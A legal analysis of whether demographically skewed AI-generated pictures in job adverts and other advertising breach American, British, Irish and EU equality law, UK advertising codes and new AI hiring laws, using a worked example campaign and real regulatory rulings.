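Race is the strongest ground for a claim based on the adverts themselves. The Second Circuit's housing decisions would carry weight with any New York judge, and the campaign repeats its message 24 times. It also places darker-skinned people in the lower-paid jobs, so the employer cannot say it never thought to show them. A sex claim is weaker because readers expect most engineers to be men, though they have less reason to expect this of managers. The ADEA also allows an age claim, which a tenant would not have. Showing 24 people under forty might suggest that older applicants need not apply, much as the phrase "recent college grad" did in North Carolina.

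A claimant whose only evidence was the pictures would be more likely to lose than win. She would be asking for the first ruling of its kind, and the employer could plausibly argue that readers take a careers page as a description of its workforce. She would also have to prove that she wanted the job and that the pictures stopped her from applying. For most people, the probable award would not justify the cost of suing.

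The pictures become much more dangerous if the hiring figures point the same way. Suppose that 28% of the employer's qualified applicants for engineering jobs are women, and that it has hired 100 engineers, of whom 12 are women. If it had hired without regard to sex, the expected number would be 28, and the shortfall in standard deviations would be

$$\frac{28-12}{\sqrt{100\times0.28\times0.72}}\approx3.6$$

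The Supreme Court has treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as grounds for suspicion. A 55-year-old woman rejected by this employer would already have a respectable sex discrimination case, and her lawyer could show a jury all 24 pictures to suggest whom the managers wanted to hire. The employer's best defense would be its saved prompts, which would show that nobody had asked for young white men.

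If an employer's hiring matched its pool of applicants, using demographically biased pictures would probably lead only to an uncomfortable meeting and some legal fees. Replacing the pictures would cost less, but if the employer also favoured particular groups when hiring, it could face claims from applicants in the majority.

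## Pictures in job adverts under British and European equality law

Britain no longer has a separate rule on discriminatory job adverts like the American clauses on indicating a preference. Under the Equality Act 2010, which covers England, Wales and Scotland, an advert is unlawful only if it breaks the general rules against discrimination. Ireland still has a separate clause for job adverts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has developed a rule about employers' public statements. All three approaches depend mainly on whether the employer seems to intend to discriminate, and a picture conveys that intention less easily than it conveys a preference.

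### Adverts under the Equality Act

An employer must not discriminate in the arrangements it makes for deciding whom to hire. The law firm Lindsays explains that these arrangements include adverts, so a discriminatory advert can lead to two kinds of legal action. An unsuccessful applicant, or someone the advert genuinely deterred from applying, can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), Britain's equality regulator, can also act, even if nobody has complained.

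Someone deterred by a job advert can claim only if she was eligible for the job. If a marketing firm advertises for "young graduates", a 50-year-old graduate can argue that the advert put her off, but someone without a degree cannot.

Under the *Equality Act 2006* (2006), the EHRC can act against an unlawful act whether or not it knows or suspects that anyone has been affected. The Act also lets it ask a court for an injunction if it thinks someone is likely to act unlawfully. The EHRC therefore avoids the hardest part of a private claim over pictures, which is proving that they stopped a particular person from applying.

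More parties can also be liable under British law than under the American job clauses. The EHRC warned in *Unlawful adverts jeopardise job opportunities says Commission* that both the advertiser and the publisher may be liable for a discriminatory advert. An online platform may be liable if it learns of such an advert and fails to remove it.

An advert is discriminatory if a reasonable person would consider it so. The *Equality Act 2010 draft code of practice* (2026), which covers services rather than jobs, keeps this test. Its example is a nightclub announcing on the radio that women get in free while men pay £5.

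This reasonable person in British law resembles the ordinary reader in American housing cases, but decides whether the employer would treat some applicants worse rather than whether the advert suggests that one group is preferred. Someone who sees two dozen pictures of young white engineers could easily believe that the company likes young white men without believing that it would reject a qualified Black woman.

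### The repealed British wording and the Irish Act

Britain used to have a rule specifically for discriminatory adverts, section 38 of the Sex Discrimination Act 1975. It covered any advert that indicated an intention to discriminate unlawfully or "might reasonably be understood as indicating" one. Job titles such as "salesgirl" or "postman" counted as showing that intention unless the advert indicated otherwise. From 2007, only the EHRC could bring proceedings under this section.

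Ireland's current law uses almost the same words. Section 10 of the *Employment Equality Act 1998* (1998), in the Law Reform Commission's updated text, applies them to every characteristic the Act protects, including race and age.

| | Britain, 1975 Act (repealed) | Britain, Equality Act 2010 | Ireland, 1998 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a job advert is unlawful | It indicates an intention to discriminate, or might reasonably be understood to | It amounts to discrimination in the arrangements for hiring | It indicates an intention to discriminate, or might reasonably be understood to |
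| Characteristics | Mainly sex | Race, sex, age and others | Race, sex, age and others |
| What the equality body can do | Bring proceedings over the advert | Act without a complainant and seek an injunction | Serve a compliance notice, or ask a court to block appointments to the advertised job |

The British change helped people whom an advert had deterred, because they can now sue for themselves. But it also removed the 1975 Act's wording on what a reader might reasonably understand an advert to mean. Under that wording, an employer that had used a neutral prompt could not have escaped liability by proving that it never meant to exclude anyone. Today the employer can argue that there was no direct discrimination because it treated all its readers alike. The reasonable-person test is a good answer to this, but it comes from official guidance. A tribunal has to take that guidance into account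 but could decide that the statute requires more.

The employer's argument is weaker under the Irish wording. However, the Irish rule that certain job descriptions automatically show an intention to discriminate applies only to a "word or phrase", so anyone who objects to a picture has to show what a reader might reasonably understand from it.

The best-known Irish case also concerned words. The employment consultancy Peninsula reports in *What You Can and Can't Say in a Job Advertisement* (2018) that Ryanair had to pay £8,000 over an advert for a "young and dynamic professional", and describes this as the first decision under the 1998 Act. A picture of young people is more ambiguous than that phrase, because readers may take them for the existing staff.

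### Official guidance on pictures

British guidance gives employers little help in choosing pictures. The Equality and Human Rights Commission's *What Equality Law Means for You as an Employer*, last updated in 2014, says that an advert must not "give the impression that you intend to discriminate". A picture can contribute to that impression, but the guide illustrates the rule with an advert for a "waitress", and none of the examples in its section on adverts involves a picture.

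The regulator revised its separate guidance on adverts in July 2024, mainly to clarify when an employer may require someone of a particular sex. Its announcement, *Discriminatory advert guidance updated* (2024), defines a discriminatory advert as one that restricts jobs or services to people with a protected characteristic. Taken literally, this definition would cover almost no pictures, because showing a man at a workbench does not restrict the job to men.

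Northern Ireland has its own equality laws and much clearer advice. In *Recruitment advertising*, the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland tells employers to consider the impression given by an advert's words and pictures together. It warns against photographs that show only men, only white people, only young people or only people without disabilities. It also advises employers who picture people in an advert to add a prominent statement welcoming all suitably qualified applicants, because without one the advert may suggest that they want only people like those pictured.

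*Inclusive Advertising* (2009), from Malta's National Commission for the Promotion of Equality, is the most detailed official text on pictures. It explains that Malta's ban on discriminatory job adverts covers pictures as well as text. If an advert for a driver shows a man, readers could think that only men may apply, whatever the text says. Including a woman may not be enough. If an advert for a manager shows a man in a suit who seems to be directing a casually dressed woman, it suggests that the company wants a male manager.

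The Maltese commission also says that an equal-opportunities statement does not make up for a discriminatory picture, because readers use the heading and image to decide whether a job is for them. It also rejects showing a man one day and a woman the next, because someone who sees only the first advert will not know about the second. Every picture of people should therefore include at least one man and one woman. Employers can also avoid the problem by using a picture without people, such as a stethoscope for a doctor's job.

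These guidelines date from 2009, are not a court ruling, and cover only discrimination between men and women. They are inconsistent about pictures of real staff. One passage allows a picture of a single employee if the advert explains who the person is, but a later passage describes this as unacceptable. An employer could not give such an explanation for a synthetic person, because there is no employee to identify.

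The Northern Irish advice is more practical for most employers. A rule requiring a man and a woman in every picture is easy to follow, but an equivalent rule for race and age would require many people in every advert. The Maltese example of the manager is still useful because it shows that a picture with equal numbers of men and women can suggest that only the men are in charge, which a company would miss if it only counted faces.

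No British or Irish tribunal appears to have settled whether pictures alone can make a job advert unlawful, nor does the EU's Court of Justice or any German, Dutch, Belgian or Nordic court or equality body. The closest EU cases concern public statements by employers or people associated with them.

### Three EU cases on public statements

In *Feryn* (C-54/07, 2008), a director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors said publicly that the company was hiring but would not recruit "immigrants". Belgium's equality body sued without identifying anyone the company had rejected. The Court held that such a statement can be direct discrimination because it is likely to deter some people from applying. It also allowed national courts to presume from the statement that the company's hiring was discriminatory, unless the company proved that its actual practice was different.

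In *Accept* (C-81/12, 2013), a man who presented himself as the leading figure of a Romanian football club, and whom the public saw that way, said he would not accept a gay player. The club objected that he had no legal power to hire anyone. The Court held that this alone did not defeat the claim, and that a national court could consider whether the club had distanced itself from his remarks.

In *NH* (C-507/18, 2020), an Italian lawyer said on the radio that he would not employ gay people at his firm, which was not recruiting at the time. The Court held that EU employment law could still apply, provided the link between the statement and the firm's recruitment was more than hypothetical.

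Britain's withdrawal from EU law could have left these decisions with little force there, but regulations made in 2023 added a similar rule to the Equality Act. As the law firm Littler explains in *New UK Regulations Preserve EU-Derived Equality Principles*, an employer may be liable for a discriminatory statement about recruitment to the public or a section of it, even when it is not hiring. A careers page could therefore expose an employer to liability even if it lists no vacancies.

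### Whether a picture is a statement

*Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) draws three conditions from *Feryn* and *NH*. The statement must be public and have a real connection with an employer's recruitment policy. It must also have a decisive influence on hiring, or at least the people affected must believe that it does.

They apply these conditions to a chatbot that produces a sentence such as "Homosexual persons should not be hired". This would usually not be direct discrimination, because a chatbot's general remark has no clear connection with any employer's hiring. It could be direct discrimination if an employer used the chatbot for recruitment.

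A generated picture on a careers page meets these conditions much more easily. The page is public and exists to recruit people, and readers will assume that whoever runs it has some say over hiring. The employer also chose to publish the picture, so it can hardly disown it on the ground that software generated it, particularly if it leaves the picture up after a complaint. A court might regard that in the same way as the football club's failure to distance itself in *Accept*.

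Deciding what a picture means is harder. In all three cases someone had said in words whom they would not employ, and in *NH* the Court required a statement's content to show an intention to discriminate. Because that requirement concerns the content, it does not necessarily protect an employer that conveyed such a message by accident. But it is not obvious how a picture of a white engineer could convey that the company will refuse everyone else.

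The best argument for including pictures is the Court's concern with deterrence. If the law forbids a remark because it discourages people from applying, it seems odd to allow a set of pictures that discourages them just as much. This argument has two weaknesses. Experiments have shown that pictures affect how attractive a company seems to minority applicants, but not that they deter people as strongly as an open refusal to hire them. A rule based only on deterrence would also forbid a truthful photograph of an all-male team. A court would therefore probably reject a claim about one picture, but might take a long, consistent series more seriously.

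Biased pictures might also count as harassment. Hacker and colleagues consider harassment law important for generative AI because it covers communication as well as decisions. But harassment requires conduct that violates someone's dignity and creates an intimidating, hostile, degrading, humiliating or offensive environment. Ordinary pictures of engineers on a website would almost never do this.

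### Pictures as indirect discrimination

A claimant could avoid arguing about what a picture means by claiming indirect discrimination. The neutral practice would be publishing whatever people the generator draws by default. A woman, for example, would have to show that this practice puts women at a particular disadvantage and that it disadvantaged her personally. The employer would then have to justify the practice as a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

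According to the *Equality Act 2010 draft code of practice*, a disadvantage can include deterrence, and a claimant does not have to explain why a practice disadvantages her group, only show that it does. A single decision counts as a practice only if it reflects how the organisation generally does things or involves some repetition. One picture might not qualify, but using the same kind of prompt for a year very probably would.

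Tribunals often compare the share of each group that a practice disadvantages. Suppose 1,000 qualified men and 200 qualified women visit a careers page, and its pictures deter 10 of the men and 20 of the women. The comparison is

$$\frac{10}{1{,}000}=1\%\quad\text{against}\quad\frac{20}{200}=10\%$$

Most of the women were not deterred, but the law does not require that a majority be deterred. A tenfold difference would be good evidence of a particular disadvantage.

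Nobody knows how many people the pictures in a job advert deter from applying, because people who leave without applying do not say why. A tribunal can accept expert or personal evidence when statistics are unavailable, but an expert would have to rely on experiments that mostly tested race and did not measure real applications.

If the claimant did prove a disadvantage, the employer would struggle to justify the pictures. Producing attractive recruitment material is a legitimate aim, but the employer could achieve it with different pictures at little extra cost, and expense alone is not a justification. Lack of intent would not prevent liability, although a tribunal may decide not to award compensation for unintentional indirect discrimination.

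### Skew that appears only across many pictures

Hacker and colleagues argue that equality law is poorly suited to the harm caused by unbalanced generated images. One picture of a white male chief executive is unobjectionable, and the problem appears only when someone counts many pictures and finds hardly anyone else. Because each user sees different results, no single output can prove the pattern. The law also usually requires an act that disadvantaged someone, so a claimant has to connect the pictures with a lost opportunity. Hacker and colleagues therefore count unbalanced output among the "hard cases" and propose changes to the law and compulsory testing of generators.

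This argument is strongest against the company that makes the generator. Its output consists of millions of pictures, most of which nobody else will ever see, and it may have no connection with any particular job.

An employer's careers page is much easier to judge. It has a fixed number of pictures, which anyone can count, and one organisation chose to publish them to recruit people. The law on indirect discrimination also exists partly to deal with patterns that can't be seen in a single case. Proving a pattern is therefore less of an obstacle to a claim against an employer than proving that the pictures disadvantaged the claimant and her group, which is difficult however many pictures there are.

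There is a gap in the law when the pattern extends across many employers, as there is for unrelated landlords under American housing law. If 40 companies each published one generated picture of a young white engineer, no single company would have produced the pattern.

The Maltese approach avoids this problem by judging each picture separately. It would require all 40 companies to change their pictures, even though one picture of one man is harmless to most people. That seems too strict as a general legal rule. It is more reasonable as advice, since an employer can't know what else an applicant has seen that day.

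### The example campaign in London

The pictures alone would probably not make the example campaign unlawful in London. A reasonable person who saw all 40 might well suspect that the employer prefers young white men as engineers and managers. Concluding that the employer would treat other applicants worse is a further step, and a tribunal would have no earlier ruling on pictures to support it.

Race is again the strongest ground for a claim, especially since London's workforce is visibly mixed. An age claim is also possible. Direct age discrimination, unlike the other kinds of direct discrimination at issue here, is lawful if the employer can justify it, but it is hard to think of a good reason for showing only engineers under forty. A British tribunal can also compensate an age claimant for injured feelings, whereas the American age statute mainly covers lost pay.

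The EHRC could act without finding an engineer whom the pictures had deterred. It would be more likely to start with a letter than a court case, and it would have little reason to continue if the employer promptly replaced the pictures. Its published examples suggest it is more concerned with adverts that openly exclude people.

As in New York, the pictures would be most dangerous to the employer in a claim by a rejected applicant. If she proved facts from which a tribunal could infer discrimination, the employer would have to prove that it had not discriminated. Pictures alone would seldom shift the burden of proof, but they could help her if the employer had also hired far fewer women than would be expected from its pool of applicants. Saved prompts would explain the pictures, but the employer would need interview notes and scores to explain its hiring, and a tribunal may draw conclusions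 against it if these are missing.

### The example campaign in Dublin

The employer is somewhat more exposed in Dublin, because the Irish test is expressly how a reader might reasonably understand the advert. The employer's neutral prompts would be almost irrelevant to that test. But the pictures must still suggest an intention to discriminate, so the employer would probably win a case based only on them.

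The Irish clause refers to "an advertisement", so how the employer published the pictures could matter. A careers page showing all 40 above a list of vacancies is arguably a single advert with a strong pattern. If the employer had used one picture in each of 40 separate adverts, it could argue that each advert was harmless. An equal-opportunities statement would help in either case, although the Maltese commission would disagree.

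The most serious consequence in Dublin might be a delay in hiring rather than compensation. If the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission persuaded a court that there were grounds to believe an advert might be unlawful, the court could stop the employer from appointing anyone to the job until the case was decided. This is an unlikely response to a set of pictures, but an employer with an urgent engineering vacancy would have a strong incentive to take them down before the hearing.

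## Harmful stereotypes under advertising standards codes

In advertising codes, a harmful stereotype is a portrayal of a group that is likely to cause harm or serious offence, whether or not the advert denies anyone anything. For example, a cereal advert might show a generated family in which the mother serves breakfast and clears the table while everyone else eats. Most discrimination statutes would not apply because nobody has lost a job, a home or a loan, but an advertising code might.

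### The British rules

Two industry committees write Britain's codes. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) covers print, posters and online adverts, and its sister committee, BCAP, covers television and radio. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which a levy on advertising pays for, decides whether adverts comply. Three of CAP's rules matter most for pictures of people:

| CAP rule | What it requires | Characteristics |
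|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | A sense of responsibility to consumers and society | None named |
| 4.1 | Nothing likely to cause serious or widespread offence | Particular care over race, sex, age, disability and others |
| 4.9 | No gender stereotypes likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence | Gender |

According to CAP's advice on gender, rule 4.9 on gender stereotypes and its broadcast equivalent, rule 4.14, took effect in June 2019 after an ASA review found that some stereotypes restrict how people see themselves and others. No rule specifically covers racial stereotypes, so the ASA deals with them under rules 1.3 and 4.1.

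CAP and BCAP's *Advertising guidance on avoiding racial and ethnic stereotypes likely to cause harm* distinguishes harm from offence. Harm is real-world damage, which may be physical, mental or social. Offence is a breach of accepted standards that upsets or insults people, and it breaks the rules only if it is serious or widespread. A picture could do harm without upsetting anyone, for example by helping to persuade girls that engineering is not for them.

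An advert can show a stereotype without breaking rule 4.9. CAP and BCAP's *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* expressly allows adverts to show a woman cleaning the house, a man doing DIY, or people of only one sex. An advert risks breaking the rule when it suggests that a role always belongs to one gender, that it is the only role open to that gender, or that nobody else ever does it. The guidance on racial stereotypes applies the same standard and counts employment among the roles.

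According to CAP, the ASA looks at how viewers are likely to interpret an advert, whatever the advertiser intended. A neutral prompt is therefore no defence, as under the American ordinary-reader test. But the message has to be stronger to breach the UK code than to breach American housing law, where suggesting a preference is enough.

### How a complaint proceeds

Anyone can complain to the ASA free of charge, and one complaint is enough to start a case. The complainant need not have wanted the product or lost anything. Some cases end quickly because the advertiser agrees to change the advert. Otherwise the ASA asks the advertiser for its defence, and for television adverts it also hears from Clearcast, which checks adverts before broadcast. The ASA's Council then decides, and the ASA publishes a ruling that names the advertiser. Either side can ask an independent reviewer to examine the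 decision.

If the ASA rules against an advertiser, the advertiser must not run the advert again in the same form. The ASA cannot fine anyone, but if the advertiser ignores the ruling, it can publicise this, ask publishers and platforms to refuse the advertiser's adverts, or refer the advertiser to another body. Referral is a weaker threat over a stereotype than over a false claim, because Trading Standards, the usual destination, deals mainly with misleading and unfair selling. Broadcasters can face heavier penalties because Ofcom, their statutory regulator, can fine them.

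### Where the line falls on gender

The ruling most relevant to a careers page full of male engineers concerned PCSpecialist, a maker of custom computers. Its 2019 television advert showed three men using computers while a voice-over praised "the creators, the editors, the music makers", coders and others. Eight people complained, and the company replied that 87.5% of its customers were male and that the men in the advert represented them.

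The ASA upheld the complaints. It accepted that an advert may show only men, but found that this one implied only men could excel in several desirable careers, because it celebrated excellence in those careers while repeatedly cutting to men. Three people picked at random from PCSpecialist's customers would all be male about 67% of the time ($0.875^3 \approx 0.67$). An advert can therefore roughly match a reasonable benchmark and still break the rule.

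On the same day in August 2019, the ASA upheld complaints of gender stereotyping against a Volkswagen advert and rejected similar complaints against one for Buxton bottled water. Volkswagen's advert, on the theme of adapting and achieving, showed male astronauts and a male para-athlete, then a woman sitting beside a pram. It also showed a female climber, but she was asleep and appeared so briefly that many viewers would miss her. The ASA found that the advert contrasted adventurous men with passive or caring women. Buxton's advert showed a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower. These activities were also stereotypical, but the law firm Wiggin (2019) reports that the ASA thought viewers would notice the characters' equal drive and talent more than their occupations.

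Adding someone of the other sex does not necessarily remove a gender stereotype from an advert. In 2021 the ASA ruled against a television advert for JML's cleaning tool in which four women described using it, some of them to clean up after other people. JML then added a male presenter who demonstrated the tool. In 2024 the ASA ruled against the new version too, because he appeared as an expert employee while the women talked about cleaning their own homes and a female co-host assisted him. An employer that adds one woman to its pictures of engineers should therefore check whether she is shown doing engineering work or only assisting.

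Clearcast, whose job is to check adverts, had defended both JML adverts and PCSpecialist's. Its repeated disagreement with the ASA suggests that a marketing department will also find some rulings hard to predict.

The wording that accompanies an image can determine whether an ad presents a harmful stereotype. In May 2026 the ASA upheld a complaint about an Amazon listing for a radiator shelf that included the line "Girls can also install it easily". The seller said it had meant that beginners could install it. A picture of a woman fitting the shelf would have been harmless without that line.

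### Two rulings on race

The Ministry of Justice ran a Facebook advert in 2022 to recruit prison officers. It showed a white officer talking to a Black prisoner, who had his back to the camera and an afro comb in his hair. One person complained. The ministry responded that both men were real, that prisons hold people of many ethnicities, and that the picture accounted for less than 5% of its spending on a campaign that used varied images.

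The ASA upheld the complaint, reasoning that the hair and comb emphasised the prisoner's race over his individuality and that, in a prison scene, this perpetuated a stereotype of Black men as criminals. The rest of the campaign did not change its decision, because people scrolling through Facebook were likely to see the advert on its own.

This was the ASA's second ruling on the ad. In its first, in November 2022, the ASA objected to the contrast between the officer's positive qualities and the "negative casting of the black prisoner", as Civil Service World's *MoJ loses appeal over prison-jobs advert banned for racial stereotyping* reports. An independent reviewer found "serious flaws" in that ruling, according to HuffPost UK's *Watchdog Raps Government Over Ad Showing White Prison Officer And Black Inmate*. In May 2023 the ASA replaced it with a ruling that reached the same result on narrower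 grounds. On those grounds, a picture showing the prisoner's face might well have been acceptable.

The ASA had rejected complaints in 2021 that linked a KFC advert showing two Black men in one of its restaurants to an old racist stereotype about fried chicken. CAP explains that the ASA did not think the advert suggested Black people were more likely than others to eat fried chicken, because it showed customers of several ethnicities and did not mock the men. Both KFC's advert and the ministry's put Black men in a setting associated with a stereotype. The other customers helped KFC because they were in the same advert, whereas the ministry's more varied pictures were in separate ones.

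The order of pictures can also convey a harmful stereotype. In August 2025 the ASA ruled against a television advert for Sanex shower gel that used models with different skin colours in a before-and-after sequence. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the ASA accepted that the company meant to show the product worked for everyone. The sequence still presented Black skin as the problem and white skin as the improved result.

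### When software makes or chooses the picture

The British advertising codes make no exception for AI. The ASA's *AI and Deepfakes* describes bias in AI tools as a compliance problem. It says advertisers remain responsible for any output they use and should check it for harmful, discriminatory stereotypes.

An advert for the clothing company Stripe & Stare appeared on a gaming website and showed a model with an unbuttoned top. Google's Performance Max system had picked the image automatically from the company's own site, according to Mondaq's *After the ASA upholds complaints against Nike, Lacoste and Superdry*, but the ASA still held the company primarily responsible.

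RPC's *ASA rules against brand for an ad it had never seen* describes a case that went further. The ASA ruled against Golden Vape over a search advert for e-cigarettes that a third-party website had generated from the seller's eBay listing, although Golden Vape said it had never advertised through Google. The ASA objected to advertising the product, not to how anyone was portrayed, but by the same reasoning, an employer would find it difficult to deny responsibility for a picture that a platform had altered after upload.

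Most of the ASA's rulings on AI and stereotypes concern sexualised pictures of women, often in adverts for AI apps. One ruling concerned an advert for AI Mirror, a photo editor. Its maker, Polyverse, said that an agency had uploaded the advert and an algorithm had placed it in a game, but the ASA found Polyverse in breach. In March 2026 the ASA upheld eight complaints about a video tool's advert, which appeared to show software removing a young woman's clothes (Lewis Silkin, *ASA upholds complaints about ad for AI tool*, 2026). Gordons' *ASA ruling on mobile app* describes another 2026 case, involving five AI-generated images of women that strongly implied a sexual act. The advertiser never replied to the ASA, which has little power over companies that ignore it because it cannot fine them.

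None of these cases involved an image generator that produced a picture of a white man because the prompt did not mention race or sex. The ASA has made clear who is responsible for such a picture in an advert, but it does not appear to have decided whether a series of them would be a harmful stereotype, so the rulings on conventional adverts are still the best guide.

### Spain, Australia and the United States

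Spain has put part of this idea into law. Since 2004, its General Advertising Act has banned adverts that present women in a degrading or discriminatory way, including by linking them to stereotyped behaviour that contributes to violence against women. Public bodies, such as the national Women's Institute, can ask a court to stop an advert. A court order is harder to ignore than an ASA ruling, but the violence requirement sets a high threshold, and a picture of a male engineer would fall far short of it.

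Australia relies on self-regulation, as Britain does. Its complaints body, Ad Standards, applies a code from the national advertisers' association that forbids adverts that discriminate against or vilify a group. In its *Case Report* (2024), Ad Standards dismissed a complaint about a television advert for cleaning products. In the advert, a woman said that women do 113% more cleaning at home and that some men make excuses, then a man surrounded by cleaning tools said he didn't know how. A British regulator could have upheld or dismissed the same complaint. CAP and BCAP's guidance warns against jokes about men's incompetence at household tasks, but it allows stereotypes that challenge their own negative effects, and this man was apparently pretending not to know how to clean.

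The United States has no general equivalent, partly because the First Amendment protects truthful advertising that promotes something lawful. The government needs a substantial interest to restrict such advertising. A job advert can lose this protection if it promotes illegal discrimination, as in *Pittsburgh Press*, but a cereal advert showing a hard-working mother promotes a lawful product. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017), the Supreme Court also struck down a ban on registering trademarks that disparage a group. A federal law modelled on rule 4.9 would probably fail in court. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal regulator of advertising, acts against deceptive and unfair practices but has no general power over offensive portrayals.

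The First Amendment restricts only the government, so American advertisers could still voluntarily adopt a code like CAP's, but they have done so only in part. Their main self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, examines whether claims are true, and a sister body discourages stereotypes in adverts aimed at children.

### Absence is not a breach

Advertising codes regulate how an advert portrays people, but demographic skew often means that some groups are missing. CAP states in its advice on age that the codes do not require adverts to be demographically representative. The ASA's *The Depiction of Older People in Advertising*, which used focus groups and a survey of more than 4,000 British adults, found that many older people felt invisible in mainstream advertising. No single advertiser can be in breach because of this, since the complaint is about advertising as a whole.

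A mild skew is even harder to challenge. Suppose 40% of real managers are women, but only 30% of the managers a company's generator draws are. Over hundreds of adverts, it would leave out many women, but a viewer who saw a few of the adverts would probably see a female manager, and nothing would suggest that only men do the job.

### The example campaign

CAP confirms that its harm and offence rules apply to job adverts, although it leaves discrimination to the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The ASA's remit therefore covers the example campaign's London adverts. If the employer ran its 24 pictures of engineers and managers as separate Facebook adverts, each would almost certainly comply, because a man at a workbench is the kind of stereotypical role that the guidance permits.

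Judging each advert on its own hurt the Ministry of Justice, because its other pictures were varied. The same approach would help this employer, because its problem is visible only when the pictures are seen together. Under American housing law, by contrast, Macklowe was liable because of repetition across its adverts.

The employer would be at much greater risk if it combined the pictures. A recruitment video that cut between the 24 men while a narrator talked about brilliant minds would closely resemble PCSpecialist's advert. If the video also included the 16 cleaners and receptionists, it would contrast the sexes, as Volkswagen's did, and white professionals with darker-skinned service staff. Under the racial guidance, such contrasts need careful handling, and a complaint on either ground would have a good chance of success. The outcome for a careers page showing all 40 pictures is less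 certain. CAP's code covers a company's own website where it promotes goods, services or opportunities, which probably includes a page of vacancies, but a set of still pictures without a narrator conveys a weaker message. The employees' apparent youth would probably not breach the rules in any of these formats.

If the employer lost, it would have to withdraw the advert, and the ruling would be public. Withdrawal might make little difference by then. The Ministry of Justice's picture last ran in August 2022, more than two months before the first ruling, and newspapers were still writing about it the following May.

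## Laws written for AI: hiring duties and labels for synthetic people

Discrimination law and advertising codes apply to a generated picture much as they apply to a photograph. Several newer laws apply only when someone uses AI. Some regulate AI in hiring, and others require labels for synthetic people. Lawmakers wrote the hiring laws mainly for screening tools, so whether those laws cover a generated picture depends on a few words in each one.

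### Whether making a picture counts as using AI in hiring

A recruiter who generates a picture and then pays Facebook to show it uses AI twice, once to draw the person and once to decide who sees the advert. Five laws treat these uses differently:

| Law | Making the picture | Choosing who sees the advert | In force | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recruitment entry | Outside, with an ordinary generator | Inside, for specific vacancies | 2 December 2027 | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
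| Illinois HB 3773 | Probably inside | Inside | 1 January 2026 | Usual civil rights remedies |
| California regulations | Inside only through a general rule on recruitment | Inside | 1 October 2025 | Usual civil rights remedies |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Outside | Apparently outside | 1 January 2027 | Set by consumer protection law |
| Texas HB 149 | Inside if the user intends to discriminate | Inside if the user intends to discriminate | 1 January 2026 | $10,000 to $200,000 |

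The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines by their purpose. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the employment category covers AI intended for recruiting or selecting people, in particular to "place targeted job advertisements", filter applications or evaluate candidates. Placing an advert most naturally means distributing it rather than illustrating it. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* describes the advertising tools as those that determine which users see specific vacancies.

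Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk on this ground only if the developer's intended purpose includes a listed use. A general image generator is intended for drawing anything, so it is not high-risk on this ground even when a recruiter uses it for a job advert. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* adds that employer-branding adverts not tied to a specific vacancy are also exempt.

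Some pictures could still arguably count as high-risk. Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the face in a job advert changes who sees it, so the choice of picture isn't fully separate from the choice of audience. The Commission's draft would also treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. A recruitment product that generates the person, tests several versions and picks the audience might therefore be high-risk as a whole. If an employer makes its pictures in one product and targets its adverts through another, only the advertising product would be high-risk.

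None of these high-risk duties applies yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The legal guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* puts the delay at 16 months, which moves their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Illinois comes closest to regulating generated images themselves. *Public Act 103-0804*, or HB 3773, amended the state's Human Rights Act. It defines AI to include generative AI and lists "image outputs" among the things generative AI produces. An employer may not use AI in recruitment if this "has the effect of subjecting employees to discrimination", so a neutral prompt is no defence.

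The word "employees" could limit the law. The statutory definition mentions people who work for pay and applicants for apprenticeships, but not ordinary job applicants, so an employer could argue that a woman put off by a picture on its careers page was never its employee. But a recruitment rule that did not protect applicants would do very little, and the employment law firm Ogletree describes HB 3773 as applying to them. The woman would still have to show that the picture subjected her to discrimination, which is as hard as under the general statutes.

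The same law requires employers to notify employees when they use AI for recruitment, whether or not any discrimination occurs. Under a literal reading, an Illinois firm breaks this rule if it generates one demographically balanced picture for a job advert without notifying employees. The legislature left the state's human rights department to decide when and how employers must give notice, and the department's rules could exclude pictures.

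California's regulations took effect on 1 October 2025, according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025). They define an automated-decision system as a process that "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making regarding an employment benefit". The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) gives "directing job advertisements or other recruiting materials to targeted groups" as an example. An employer that targets adverts this way must keep the system's data for four years, and evidence that the employer did or didn't test for bias is relevant to any claim. An image generator is probably not such a system, because generating a picture of an engineer doesn't decide anything about anyone's job.

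But the California regulations also forbid any recruitment activity that "expresses a preference for individuals" on a protected basis, with or without software. Recruitment includes anything that has the purpose or effect of informing someone about a job, so an illustrated advert qualifies. The clause does not mention intent, although a neighbouring one on advertising methods does. Someone who can prove that a discriminatory practice deterred them from applying counts as an applicant, and the employer can be found in violation even if that person lost no pay. A deterred engineer would therefore have a stronger starting position than under federal law. *AI Hiring Bias Rules Adopted By California Civil Rights Board* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that council members emphasised that the rules do not create new law, so it would still be unsettled whether a picture can express a preference.

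Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, would have required users of AI to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Its start date slipped from February to 30 June 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

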